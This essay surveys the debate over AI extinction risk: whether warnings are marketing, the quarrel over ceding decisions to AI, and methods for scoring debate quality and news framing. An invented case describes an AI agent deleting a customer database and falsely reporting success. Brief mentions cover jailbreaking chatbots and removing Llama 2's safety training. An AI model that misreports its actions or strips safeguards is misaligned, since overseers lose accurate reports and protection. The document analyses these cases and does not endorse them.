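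The essayist Freddie deBoer argued against heeding calls to take AI seriously, on the grounds that a truly big change won't need anyone shouting "pay attention!" when it arrives. *The left need sharper AI politics*, the New York Times column that reported his argument, replied that the change might arrive as a flood, in which case it would help to have thought about it beforehand.

### Fear as a sales pitch

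Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of Boston University academics and students who disagree about AI, argued in 2026 that incentives mislead both sides. Company heads gain when people believe their forecasts. Writers, artists and professors stand to lose income and status, so they accept weak arguments against AI, such as the claim that using chatbots is ruinous for the climate. By the group's figures, a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with the average American's total of 14 tonnes. The group took other objections seriously, including mass unemployment and extinction. They also warned that a bad motive doesn't make an argument false, which also applies to companies that warn about their own products.

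Many critics see those warnings as advertising. Bender told *National Geographic* that current tools have little in common with the thinking, feeling machines of science fiction. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she said that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argued that AI companies protect themselves in the opposite way, by flooding the public with warnings about future risks.

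In June 2026, after Anthropic published a report on AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control, the computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI companies of "doom trolling", his term for warning about the dangers of technology they continue to build. In *Dear AI Companies*, he asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious car makers existed. He argued that companies that believe their warnings must stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that companies that don't are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

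Newport's dilemma leaves out a company that believes the danger is real and also believes that a more careless rival would build the same thing. This belief is convenient, but a company can hold it sincerely. One of Newport's readers pointed out that fossil fuel companies knew about the dangers of their product in the 1970s and carried on. Another replied that those companies hid the danger, whereas AI companies advertise it. Together the two comments make the marketing theory look less obvious, because profit can keep a company doing what it knows to be harmful, but such a company usually keeps quiet about the harm.

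The theory also doesn't easily explain Meta's behavior. Meta had as much to gain from seeming powerful as its rivals did, yet its leaders didn't sign the 2023 extinction statement, and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, ridiculed the fear. Bregman added that independent academics with no shares in AI companies have also moved their forecasts forward. Some critics dismiss even calls for restraint. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute told readers to see such statements only as a way to "manufacture public trust". It is hard to imagine what a company could say that these critics wouldn't count as marketing.

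### What the warnings cost

Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column published two days after Coxon's resignation in September 2026, explained why almost anything a company says about AI now sounds suspicious. Most people find AI modestly useful, like a better search engine, so claims that it will transform their lives don't match their experience. When companies warn that it may become vastly more powerful and dangerous, people ask why they are racing to build it. Critics therefore hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". But the column added that company staff work with new models weeks before release and see early results from future ones months ahead. They may be warning about something real that outsiders cannot check.

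The same column said the companies were in "full panic" over the public's reaction. They feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections. Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* said the founders seemed baffled that people believed them. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* called the early warnings "as much a sales tactic" as a sincere prediction and reported that the hostility was turning violent.

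The theory that AI companies warn about extinction as marketing fits 2023 better than 2026. In 2023, signing a one-sentence statement about extinction carried little risk for company heads and made their products sound important. By 2026, such warnings brought demands for regulation and gave opponents something to quote. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argued that years of doom predictions had already done damage by making AI companies "far more powerful than they deserve to be". He blamed the campaigners but still wanted much more work on AI safety. The warnings' effect on business, whether good or bad, is not evidence for or against their truth.

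Lawsuits can also make old grand language public. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that litigation had revealed an old slide summing up Anthropic's hopes for the world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide was a small part of her Axios article, which set off a public quarrel among the heads of the AI companies.

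### The quarrel over handing decisions to machines

Mills wrote on 25 November that, according to people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, some of its employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the machine is safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome the prospect.

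Mills compared this with remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would really want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued in public for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

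Rival executives had been attacking the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Mills reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of giving machines authority because they feared it would add to the public backlash.

Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He complained that the article blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and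 political positioning", saying they talked about human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

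Both sides had a point. The headline was about surrendering free will, while the article described handing over "some decision-making power", which is much less. But Amodei's distinction doesn't cover his own remark about life-critical cases. A machine that decides which patient to treat first is both completing a task and exercising authority over people. Everyone in the quarrel claimed to favour human control, but they said much less about the useful question of which decisions people should keep.

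### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper replying to it, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors and many critics since have assumed that attention is limited, so fear of extinction leaves less for biased software or lost jobs.

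*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024. The researchers recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

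The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale. A dash means the published article reports no such result for that study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
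| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential harm more seriously in both studies that measured this on the five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the other three rows should show clear falls. Only the rated impact of immediate harm in Study 2 fell. After correction for multiple comparisons, that fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the larger Study 3. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

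This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, but it is weaker evidence about politics. The participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and read a few headlines once, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage and about how legislators use their time. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, is an important case against the critics, though, because it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks.

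Talk of extinction may be less powerful than both its supporters and its critics assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that such talk had not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They found that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote this ten months before Coxon's post, which got attention, though it is too early to say whether the attention will last.

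Carlini described a different way in which extreme warnings can hurt. Because the doom scenario sounds like science fiction, he wrote, many "entirely reasonable researchers" he talked to also dismissed dangers that might be only a few years away. He had in mind cheap, personalised fraud, mass surveillance, and the concentration of power in the hands of whoever controls the machines. Here the problem is guilt by association, and the experiments don't rule it out, since Hoes and Gilardi studied the general public and Carlini was talking about experts. His evidence is only his own conversations. (He wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic.)

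Carlini's remedy was for the two camps to stop fighting. He thinks their worries differ mainly in how capable each camp assumes AI will become. People who fear extinction could talk to the public about risks it is willing to hear about, and people who worry about present harms could accept that the doom scenario mostly extends their own concerns. This view fits fraud and surveillance, where a more capable system does more of the same harm. It fits misalignment less well, because the harm comes from the system's own aims and a remedy such as a privacy law would do little.

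### Crying wolf

In 2023, some people who feared AI might cause human extinction worried that the public warnings had come too early. If truly dangerous AI was twenty years away, the warnings would look silly within five, and the politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed and harder to persuade just as the danger became real. Others replied that AI would keep improving visibly, so people wouldn't consider the subject closed. But steady improvement could also reassure people if most of them saw only the benefits.

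GPT-2 shows how a false alarm can mislead people about later warnings. In 2019 Carlini represented Google at a dinner that OpenAI held to discuss the model's implications, and he meant to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now says he was right about GPT-2, which harmed nobody, but "right for the wrong reasons". The model was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people who worried about what its successors might do had the better argument.

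Something like the crying-wolf effect appeared in 2024 and 2025, when officials and commentators treated the absence of disaster as proof that the warnings were wrong, but it didn't last. According to Fortune (2026), there was no public backlash for Hinton's warning to add to when he left Google in 2023, and opposition to data centers was still barely noticeable when Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI a year later. The weak response in those years did not prevent a far larger one in 2026. People may have forgotten the earlier warnings or never heard them, and so would not have seen them as false alarms.

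The warnings of 2026 may be harder to forget, because more people heard them and some included dates. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years still leaves a chance of up to 90% that it won't happen. If the ten years pass safely, many people will remember his estimate as a failed prediction, even though it may have been sound.

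## What would count as a more reasonable debate

People can agree on what happened to the debate and still disagree on whether it improved. Fear of extinction faded in 2024 and 2025. In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan called this a "collective waking up amongst the AI doomers". He had always thought the fear "fanciful and not backed by evidence", so he saw its decline as progress. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch had hoped that chatbots would help society "come to grips with AI and (soon) AI-risk", and by that standard the decline was a step backwards.

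The word "sane" often hides this kind of disagreement. Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction, covers AI bills under the heading "The Quest for Sane Regulations", for instance in *AI #138 Part 2*. An accelerationist could use the same heading for a campaign to repeal AI regulations.

*Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) traces people's habit of seeing bias in others but not in themselves to naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is. Naive realists expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them, and they attribute disagreement to self-interest, peer pressure or media brainwashing. Looking for bias in their own thinking doesn't help much, because they usually find what seem to be good reasons for their views.

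A fair test of the debate is one that people who worry about AI risk and people who dismiss it can both pass or fail, whoever turns out to be right. Six tests come close to this: whether people make concrete claims, get their facts right, change their views when evidence arrives, answer their opponents' real arguments, give AI a priority that fits their beliefs, and hold views that one couldn't guess from their political party.

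### The Discourse Quality Index

Political scientists already have ways to score arguments. The best known is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues based it on the philosophy of Jürgen Habermas in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003). Coders divide a debate into speeches and score those that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen. The seven scales cover justification, appeals to the common good, respect, willingness to compromise and whether the speaker could talk freely.

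The justification scale runs from 0 to 3. A speaker who gives no reason scores 0. A speaker who gives a reason without connecting it to the proposal, or who only offers illustrations, scores 1. A speaker who gives one complete argument scores 2, and one who gives two or more complete arguments scores 3.

Two of the researchers behind the Discourse Quality Index tested it on a 1998 House of Commons debate about women's issues and independently agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. This shows that two people can apply the rules consistently. It doesn't show that the rules capture good deliberation, as *Conclusion and research outlook* (Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2009) acknowledges. Coders also ignore sincerity, which they can't observe, and don't judge the substance of an argument, so an orderly, courteous speech with false premises can score well.

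### Concreteness and accuracy

A claim is concrete if it names a specific system, harm, mechanism or remedy that someone could check. "AI will destroy society" names none of these. The claim that a particular chatbot explains how to make a poison when the user poses as a chemist, and that its maker should block such requests, names all four. A researcher can count how many of the four appear in each article in a random sample from each year.

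Concreteness is a misleading measure when readers mistake detail for reasoning. A story about one victim is concrete, but a conclusion that rests only on illustrations scores 1 out of 3 on the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). Counting details also favours harms that have already happened, because they come with names, dates and sums of money.

To measure accuracy, a researcher picks out the factual claims in a text, checks them against what people could have known at the time, and reports the share that pass. Bregman's claim that AI capabilities double every three months would fail, and so would the popular figure he corrected, that 95% of pilots fail. But many of the most important claims about AI are forecasts, which nobody can check yet, so a debate can score well just because its minor claims are true. A true claim can also mislead if it lacks a comparison. A report that a driverless car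 hit a cyclist may be correct and still give the wrong impression to readers who don't know how often human drivers do the same.

### Changing one's mind and answering opponents

To test whether people respond to evidence, a researcher can ask them the same question before and after it arrives. Probability theory shows roughly what to expect:

odds afterwards = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false

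Suppose a test result is three times as likely if a model is dangerous as if it is safe. Someone who thought the chance of danger was 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should move to 25% (3 to 9), and someone who thought it was 50% should move to 75%. They still disagree, but both now think danger is more likely than they did before. If each side instead becomes more confident in what it already believed, at least one of them is probably reasoning badly, unless they disagree about what the result means.

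But people also change their minds for bad reasons. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event, about an hour long, where Soares presented his book. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Among the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

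The newcomers may have reacted sensibly to good arguments they had never heard before. The experts who didn't change their minds may have been just as sensible, since they had probably already heard those arguments. But the survey can't distinguish learning from persuasion. The audience had chosen to attend, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk. Like-minded people can also encourage each other toward more extreme views, which is one reason *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) rejects change of opinion as a sign of good deliberation.

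The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) offers a scale for engagement with opponents. A speaker gets 0 for ignoring a counterargument, 1 for mentioning but disparaging it, 2 for acknowledging it neutrally, and 3 for saying something positive about it. In the AI debate, it also helps to ask whether opponents would accept the speaker's summary of their view.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) records how people concerned with present harms called the fear of extinction a fetish or a pseudo-religion, while people on the other side dismissed present harms as dumb or as a quarrel about status. According to the article, the main real disagreement is over how likely AI is to escape human control. In a more reasonable debate, critics would address that estimate rather than the other side's motives. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, suggests why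 discussing motives is tempting. Calling a warning a "marketing ploy" is a quick way to dismiss it, because so many listeners already distrust Silicon Valley.

The DQI scale can mistake politeness for engagement. One MP answered an objection with "I hear what the hon. Lady says" and scored 2, while another replied sarcastically but addressed his opponent's point and scored 1. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), which criticises the use of LLMs in democratic debate, objects that such scores "capture how agents talk, not whether they reason together".

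### Priority and party

Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone but ranks it near the bottom of political issues holds inconsistent beliefs, as does someone who thinks the danger is negligible but wants an emergency ban to prevent it. The simplest way to measure this consistency is to compare the risk people state with the rank they give AI among other issues.

Niemeyer and colleagues developed a more careful measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, which doesn't require anyone to decide who is right. Each member of a group sorts 20 to 40 statements about an issue from "most agree" to "most disagree" and ranks a few possible policies. For every pair of members, the researchers calculate how closely their answers on the statements correlate (*s*) and how closely their policy rankings correlate (*p*). People who see an issue alike should want similar policies, and people who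 see it differently should want different ones, so *s* and *p* should match. The pair's distance from a perfect match is

*d* = |*s* − *p*| / √2

Two people with *s* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.2 are 0.42 from a match, because they agree about the issue but much less about what to do. A pair with −0.3 on both measures has a distance of zero, even though they tend to disagree about both. A group's index is higher when the distances across all its pairs are smaller.

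In one case, 12 Australians considered what to do with a track through the Daintree rainforest. Their index rose from −0.07, about what random answers would produce, to 0.49 after they deliberated. The researchers think misleading claims from both environmentalists and developers had hidden how much the members already agreed. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums the researchers studied.

A group's views can be consistent and still wrong. Giving a danger low priority isn't always a mistake either, because people may believe it is real but think they can do nothing about it. Apart from the effects of question wording, surveys often don't measure priority at all. Before Soares spoke at Harvard, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but nobody had asked them which other issues should matter less.

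One test is how well a person's party alone predicts their view of AI risk. A weaker link is better, because a voter's party has no bearing on whether a model can deceive its makers. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* warns that when opinions sort into fixed camps, a society loses its "surprising validators", people who help the two sides understand each other by holding a view that others don't expect from their side. Senator Cruz was one when he voiced alarm about AI in September 2026.

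But a weak link between party and views on AI may only mean that the parties haven't taken a position yet and most voters haven't thought about it. A strong link may come from an honest difference in values, such as how far people trust regulators. So the test works better for beliefs about what AI can do than for opinions about laws.

### When the tests conflict

Suppose newspapers stop writing about loss of control and write about voice-cloning fraud instead, naming the victim, the software and the amount stolen each time. The debate becomes more concrete and probably more accurate. But if loss of control is a serious danger, the debate has also become worse at dealing with what matters most. Measures of concreteness and accuracy would not show this, because loss of control has not yet produced any victims to name. Researchers can reduce the problem by scoring whether a claim explains a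 mechanism separately from whether it names a harm. Someone warning of a future danger can't name its victims, but can explain how it would come about and what evidence would count against it.

Real debates also do well on some measures and badly on others. Bächtiger and Lindell compared parliamentary debates in four countries with Europolis, a 2009 forum in which European citizens discussed migration. About 10% of the citizens' contributions contained at least two complete arguments, compared with 39% in the parliaments, but only 4% were disrespectful, compared with 24%. When millions of new people join a debate, it could therefore become less well argued and more courteous at the same time. Accuracy can also conflict with independence from party. If one party has its facts right and the other doesn't, supporters of the first will hold accurate views that can be predicted from their party.

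Adding the scores together would hide these conflicts, so it is better to report each test separately. There is also no agreed way to add them, even for the DQI, as Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) note in *From DQI to C-DQI*.

### The VET framework

*VET* (Morris, 2026) proposes a way to describe the position a text takes on AI, using the three dimensions that its name stands for. Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wants to help the public "vet" exaggerated claims.

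Valence is how negative or positive the text is about AI. It covers effects such as lost jobs or new medicines, attitudes to related matters such as capitalism, and any good or bad motives the writer sees in the AI. Effectiveness is how well the writer thinks AI works, including its accuracy, its reliability and how close it comes to human ability. Trajectory is how fast the writer expects change. Morris applies it separately to technical progress, adoption and impact, since AI may find promising drugs quickly while patient trials still take years.

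She uses the dimensions to define four common narratives.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Her examples of hype include essays by Altman and Amodei predicting that AI will bring abundance. She cites Yudkowsky and Soares's book as an example of doom and Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* as an example of denial. For normalcy she cites the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and other inventions that took decades to change the economy.

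Morris thinks all four views exaggerate. Believers in hype forget that driverless cars have spread slowly despite good safety records, and that many problems have no technical solution. Doom may lead people to overestimate unlikely events. It may also lead them to trust AI too much, because it makes AI seem so capable. Those who deny that AI works overlook its successes in programming and medicine, and demand perfection when it would be fairer to compare AI's errors with those of humans. Normalcy is the mildest of the four, and she thinks an earlier classification would probably have treated it as the balanced view. But she argues that it could leave people unprepared, and points to AI's new results in mathematics and to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which had found many critical security flaws.

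The framework is useful for tracking which positions become more common, but it doesn't measure how well anyone argues for them. A careful book and a slogan can fall into the same category. The framework also doesn't account for probability. Morris counts Hinton among the most influential voices of doom while citing estimates from him of 10%, 20% and 50%, and a person who says 10% expects humanity to survive. Altman and Amodei appear both as writers of hype and as signatories of the extinction statement, so the categories suit texts better than people. Morris also criticises doom for exaggerating "extremely low-probability events", which takes a side in the dispute over how likely those events are.

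### Who does the scoring

Morris placed the narratives herself, reports no second coder, and describes the paper as "the opinion of the author". The coders in the Commons study had helped write the rules they applied. In both cases, readers have to trust the judgement of people with a stake in the scheme.

Researchers now often use LLMs to score debates. Shizgal and colleagues had models from several companies score 100 transcripts of Israeli parliamentary committees, on the theory that models with different biases will agree only if the scoring rules are clear. They warn that agreement between models doesn't show that the scores are valid.

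*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge matters. Three models scored 35 debates that one of them, GPT-6-sol, had generated. It gave its own debates 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while the two models from other companies gave them 1.95 on average. Those two agreed fairly well about respect (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance) but poorly about justification (0.27). Justification is the scale closest to reasoning, and they were least reliable on it, which is a reason to be cautious about any automatic scoring, including the classifier used on posts from the forum LessWrong. A sensible precaution would be to have one coder who is worried about AI risk and one who is dismissive of it score the same texts, without knowing who wrote them, and to publish both sets of scores.

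### Two comments on one failure

An invented case shows how the scoring works. An online shop asks an AI agent to clear out old orders. The agent deletes the whole customer database and reports that the job went well. Staff restore the data from a backup within nine hours, but two days of orders are lost for good. One reader is alarmed:

> An AI agent deleted a shop's entire customer database and then reported that the job had gone well. The shop never got any of its data back. In two years agents like this will be running hospitals. Anyone who calls the deletion a glitch is protecting the companies. No agent should be able to delete anything without a person's approval.

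Another is dismissive:

> It's a word-guessing program that was able to delete data. It wrote "job done" because that's what usually comes after a job. The shop had a backup, was running again in nine hours and lost nothing. The doomers will call this a robot rebellion because they use fear as marketing. A program that can't tidy up old orders isn't going to take over the world.

Two of the tests require more evidence than a single comment. Suppose the shop publishes its records, which confirm that most of the data was recovered and show that the agent had logged an error before it reported success. The alarmed reader withdraws the claim about the data. The dismissive reader ignores the logged error, although an agent doesn't usually report "job done" after logging one. In a questionnaire, the alarmed reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and ranks AI ninth out of ten political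 issues. The dismissive reader puts the chance near zero and ranks AI tenth.

| Measure | Alarmed | Dismissive |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness (0 to 4) | 3: no mechanism | 2: no harm or remedy |
| Accuracy of checkable claims | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Changes view with evidence | Yes | No |
| Engagement (0 to 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Priority fits belief | No | Yes |
| Independent of party | Needs a larger sample | Needs a larger sample |
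| VET valence | Negative | Neutral or negative |
| VET effectiveness | Strong or weak | Weak |
| VET trajectory | Fast | Slow |

Neither reader does better on every test, and the dismissive one passes the priority test whether or not they are right about the risk. Both score 1 for engagement because they mention an opposing view only to attack the people who hold it. A strict coder using the Discourse Quality Index would skip the dismissive comment because it doesn't propose anything.

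The alarmed comment is hard to place on VET. A coder who focuses on the false report may see a system clever enough to deceive and classify the comment as doom. A coder who focuses on the botched job will see an unreliable system that is spreading too fast, and none of the four narratives combines weak effectiveness with a fast trajectory. The dismissive comment is closer to denial if the coder reads "word-guessing program" as contemptuous, and closer to normalcy if the coder reads it as merely indifferent.

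## Whether news and forum discussion became more concrete

If using a chatbot teaches people to argue about particular systems and remedies, news stories and forum posts should have named systems, harms, mechanisms and remedies more often after November 2022. Several groups of researchers have counted topics and phrases in large collections of text from these years. Most were measuring something else, such as alarm or novelty, so their counts are only indirect evidence of concreteness.

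### News in the year around the launch

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after it. They searched 18 of the world's most visited free news sites, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. Earlier researchers had relied heavily on the *New York Times* and similar papers, although the wider public gets more of its news from free sites. The search produced 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, with 49,120 sentences about it. The monthly number of articles rose from 132 to 842, which is about six times as many. (The paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise, but this doesn't fit the monthly figures.)

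Software then labelled each sentence with "frames", which are types of situation with set roles. The verb "warn", for example, signals a Warning frame, which has roles for the speaker and the topic. Frames for statements, which include quotations from experts, rose from 2.5% to 3.5% of all frames, and frames for leaders, such as company heads and politicians, rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings tripled as a share of all frames.

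In these counts, frames that name the person or thing at risk became 1.4 times as common relative to all frames, while frames that call something risky or harmful, without having to say for whom, became 1.9 times as common. Ryazanov and colleagues suspected that talk of AI risk was growing vaguer. To check this, they drew 200 danger-related sentences at random from each half of the year. Two annotators, a computer scientist and a social scientist, independently marked whether AI was the source of the danger and what kind of danger it was.

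The table shows their results as shares of the 200 sentences. The last two rows are calculated from the first two, assuming that AI was the source of every unspecified threat.

| | Annotator 1, before | Annotator 1, after | Annotator 2, before | Annotator 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is the source of danger | 35% | 64% | 31% | 67.5% |
| Threat is broad or unspecified | 13% | 28% | 16% | 30.5% |
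| Threat is specific | 22% | 36% | 15% | 37% |
| Unspecified threats as a share of all AI dangers | 37% | 44% | 52% | 45% |

Mentions of unspecified threats roughly doubled. Mentions of specific threats grew by about as much or more, mainly because text generators had made new kinds of fraud and abuse possible, from cheating in school exams to convincing scam emails. Among the sentences that treated AI as a danger, the unspecified share rose for one annotator and fell for the other, and both changes could be chance in samples this small. News about AI therefore became much more alarmed, but there is no good evidence that it became either vaguer or more concrete.

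The method probably exaggerates vagueness in both periods. It covers only sentences that mention AI explicitly, so "experts warn of the dangers of AI" counts as unspecified even if the next sentence describes those dangers. The periods also differ for reasons other than how individual journalists wrote. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles date from before ChatGPT's launch, and coverage on the Indian sites grew roughly tenfold, so some of the new alarm may come from outlets that had hardly covered AI before. The second period also includes the open letter of March 2023 and ends the day after the extinction statement, so some of the extra warnings came from news about the letter and the statement.

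About 1.9% of AI news articles mentioned AGI in both periods, but the number that did rose from 15 to 100 as AI coverage grew. Someone who read the news in general was therefore far more likely to come across the idea.

### Health stories after the alarm

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, followed discussion of LLM use in health for two years after ChatGPT's launch. They collected 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts. The tone was generally positive and became more so by the end of 2024. Most items were "episodic", meaning they dealt with isolated cases rather than effects on society or the health system.

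Zhou and colleagues found that when people mentioned risks at all, they usually described a problem with the quality of the information, such as a wrong answer. They rarely explained that an LLM composes its answer from probabilities instead of looking it up. A story about one patient and one chatbot is concrete in that it names a system and perhaps a harm, but without that explanation, readers don't learn why the chatbot might make another mistake or why the first one sounded so confident.

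Journalists and press officers more often placed a case in a wider context, while people on TikTok and Reddit wrote more about wellbeing and mental health and paid little attention to risks. This is weak evidence against the view that people learn about chatbots' faults by using them. Ordinary users speak for themselves on those two platforms, but those who post about a chatbot and their health may be unusually pleased with it. The data begin with ChatGPT's launch, so they can't show whether earlier discussion of AI in medicine was any better.

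### LessWrong before and after the launch

Members of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, had been discussing AI risk for over a decade when ChatGPT came out. They are not representative of the public. In a 2023 survey of users, the median age was 29, nearly nine in ten respondents were male, and more than half worked in computing. Moderators also review each newcomer's first contributions, and established members' votes count for more. But the forum's posts can show whether ChatGPT changed how people who already knew the arguments wrote.

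Researchers compared 884 posts from the year before the launch and the year after, all tagged as AI risk or alignment on the forum. They began by reading a few posts closely and found two styles. In "abstract" posts, people reason about future systems whose own behaviour leads to catastrophe. In "tangible" posts, they discuss what current systems can do, usually when used by someone who wants to cause harm.

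To sort all the posts, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each style. In one abstract example, nanobots take apart all matter on Earth to make paperclips. In one tangible example, people get round ChatGPT's safety rules to obtain harmful content. A small language model turned every post and every example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The researchers then gave each post a score for each style:

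score = 0.7 × similarity to the closest example + 0.3 × average similarity to all 32 examples

Suppose a post has a similarity of 0.50 to the closest abstract example and 0.30 to the abstract examples on average. Its abstract score is 0.35 + 0.09 = 0.44. If its tangible score is 0.34, it counts as abstract.

Three people also sorted 40 of the posts by hand, then discussed them until they agreed. The software matched their final answers on 34 of them (85%). Before the discussion, any two of the people had agreed about 80% of the time, so the software did about as well as a person. But 40 posts is a small sample, and the software's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 93%. The hand-sorting also showed that many posts mix the two styles, so the researchers measured the change in four ways.

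- **Simple count.** Tangible posts rose from 28.5% to 39.5% of the total.
- **Weighted count.** Posts counted for more if their winning score was high. The tangible share rose here too.
- **Lean.** For each post, the researchers subtracted the abstract score from the tangible score. The average lean moved toward tangible, and they describe this as the most cautious estimate of the effect.
- **Lean of the clearer posts.** They kept only the 55% of posts with a winning score of at least 0.35. The average lean rose by 0.044, which is 0.41 standard deviations.

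The researchers call the last result "medium-to-large", but by the usual convention, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, it is a little below medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random post from the later year would score as more tangible than one from the earlier year about 61% of the time. GPT-4's release in March 2023 brought a smaller shift of 0.29 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at the clearest posts. On the simple count, about 60% of posts were still abstract in the year after ChatGPT's release.

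The method may account for part of the shift. At least one of the tangible examples mentions ChatGPT by name, so a later post could score as more tangible just because it uses a current product as an illustration.

"Tangible" also doesn't mean quite the same as concrete. In one tangible post, the writers reported that they had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200. Their post is concrete because they named the system, the method and the danger. In one abstract post, the writer argued that almost any plan powerful enough to achieve some superhuman feat would kill everyone if carried out. This describes a mechanism but no particular system. But tangible posts are also mostly about misuse, and abstract ones mostly about misalignment. A laboratory test in which a current model deceives its overseers would be concrete evidence about misalignment, so it fits neither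 style well. The change on LessWrong may therefore mean that members wrote more about misuse, and only partly that they wrote more concretely.

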